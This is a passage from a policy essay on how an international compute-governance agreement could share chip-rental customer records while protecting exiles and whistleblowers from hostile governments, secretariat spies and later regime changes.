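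A state can join an agreement, report its own computing and admit inspectors without ever receiving a customer's name. Under tiered access, every member would learn whether others were complying, but only members with a good record could ask for customers' names. China might well reject a lower tier than the United States. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by proposing equal access for the two countries.

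States might more easily accept a restriction that applied to all of them, such as a rule that no state could receive the records of its own citizens or former residents who live abroad. This would bind the United States as well as China, and it would remove most of the direct danger to exiles. However, providers would have to record customers' nationality and past residence, which would add sensitive information to their files. The rule also wouldn't stop one state from using another to get around it.

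Reciprocity, under which each state gets as much data as it gives, may protect companies but not exiles. If state B leaks usage records from state A's leading laboratory, A can do the same to B's. Exiles lack this protection because they mostly move in one direction. Many Chinese dissidents live in democracies, but few dissidents from democracies rent chips in China. A democracy would in effect be trading information about refugees for information about companies. Reciprocity can also discourage states from refusing requests for data, as it can with financial intelligence units.

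The third possibility is an international secretariat that alone sees customers' names. Each member would report its large customers to the secretariat, whose staff would look for split runs and tell members only whether they had found a violation. This is the best of the three options for protecting exiles from an authoritarian member while still giving that member equal rights. But it also puts every large customer's name in one place, which spies will target.

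### Keeping spies out of the secretariat

Governments, including democracies, have used international staff for spying. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who held one of the most senior posts in the UN secretariat, secretly worked for the CIA before he defected in 1978. In 1999, US officials acknowledged that American spies had served undercover on the UN teams inspecting Iraq's weapons.

The closest precedent for a leak of customer records comes from Twitter. According to US prosecutors, Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi engineer at the company, looked up thousands of accounts for the Saudi government in 2015, including accounts of its critics. He flew to Saudi Arabia the day after Twitter confronted him. Scher and colleagues note that staff of the International Atomic Energy Agency face criminal penalties for leaks. But such penalties are a weak deterrent when the employee can return home to the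 government that ordered the leak.

It is safer to assume that some employees will secretly work for a government, and to limit what each can do, than to rely on hiring only citizens of democracies. China would probably not give its companies' names to such a staff, and an employee with a Canadian passport may have parents in Shanghai whom the police can pressure. Staff who look for split training runs could see codes instead of customer names, and only a confirmed match would justify decoding a name. The system should not allow searches by personal name.

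The secretariat could also divide the decryption key among five people so that any three of them together could open the registry, but no fewer. Suppose each has a 10 percent chance of secretly working for a government. If any one of them could open the registry alone, the chance that at least one spy had access would be 41 percent. If it takes three, the chance that there are enough spies to open it falls to 0.9 percent. These figures assume that the five act independently, which people who answer to the same government or alliance may not do. The treaty should therefore divide the key among people from countries that rarely act together. One drawback is that any three holders could also keep the registry locked during a real emergency.

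Adding fictitious customers to the registry would help detect leaks. If a firm that exists only in the registry receives a phishing email, someone has probably copied its entry. Outside inspectors are also needed, because organizations tend to put too few resources into monitoring themselves. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) found no significant concerns about how Europol searches a shared European police database. But it also found that Europol lacked the resources to monitor these searches proactively and mostly reacted to problems.

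Scher and colleagues' draft treaty has conflicting rules on whistleblowers. It requires the technical body to conceal their identities and makes any unauthorized disclosure a violation, but its clause requiring unfiltered transfers of information to the United States and China makes no exception for their names. If a Chinese engineer reported a secret data center, the staff would have to break one of these rules. If only a secretariat could see names, it would need a clear rule that confidentiality comes first, and staff who could refuse a superpower without losing their jobs.

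### When a trusted government misuses a record

A democracy with a good human rights record can still use its strength to get data. Since 2022, the United States has required countries that want to keep visa-free travel to agree to exchange data on travelers. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, analyzed a leaked draft of the framework agreement with the EU. The draft provides for automated exchange of personal data, including biometrics. EDRi argues that the draft departs significantly from the negotiating instructions EU governments had adopted a few months earlier. EDRi campaigns against such exchanges, but the pressure it describes is real, and a small state that hosts American chips would feel it in a compute agreement too. If the top tier of access meant fewer checks, the United States would face the fewest, so every request should go through the same review, whoever makes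 it. The purpose rule should also forbid members to pass usage figures to their own companies, since even a democracy with little interest in persecuting a foreign laboratory may be eager to overtake it.

A government that deserves trust when it receives a record can later lose power. When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, they gained control of databases with the fingerprints and other details of Afghan soldiers and police officers. Foreign donors had supported these databases to help the previous government. A compute agreement could cut off access automatically after a coup or a canceled election, but this would protect only records not yet sent.

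When a state changes government, the new government inherits roughly the number of records that arrive each year multiplied by the number of years the state keeps them. If state A receives 40 names a year and keeps them for five years, as the US Treasury is allowed to do with SWIFT's messages, a new government inherits 200. If A must delete each record after six months, it inherits 20. Such a deadline could hamper a long investigation, and it works only if the old government obeyed it.

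B could also show records to A's officials without sending copies. For the bank-data review, the US Treasury let the EU's team read some of the classified material only on Treasury premises. Reading rooms work well for large files but protect an exile much less, because an official can memorize one name and address.

Suspending sharing has the same limit, since it can't recall records already sent. After a leak, B can still warn the person exposed at once, help them move, and protect them from deportation. Scher and colleagues want states to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, travel documents and safe transit. States could have the same duty to customers whose names an agreement has exposed, though this would come too late for relatives A has already arrested.
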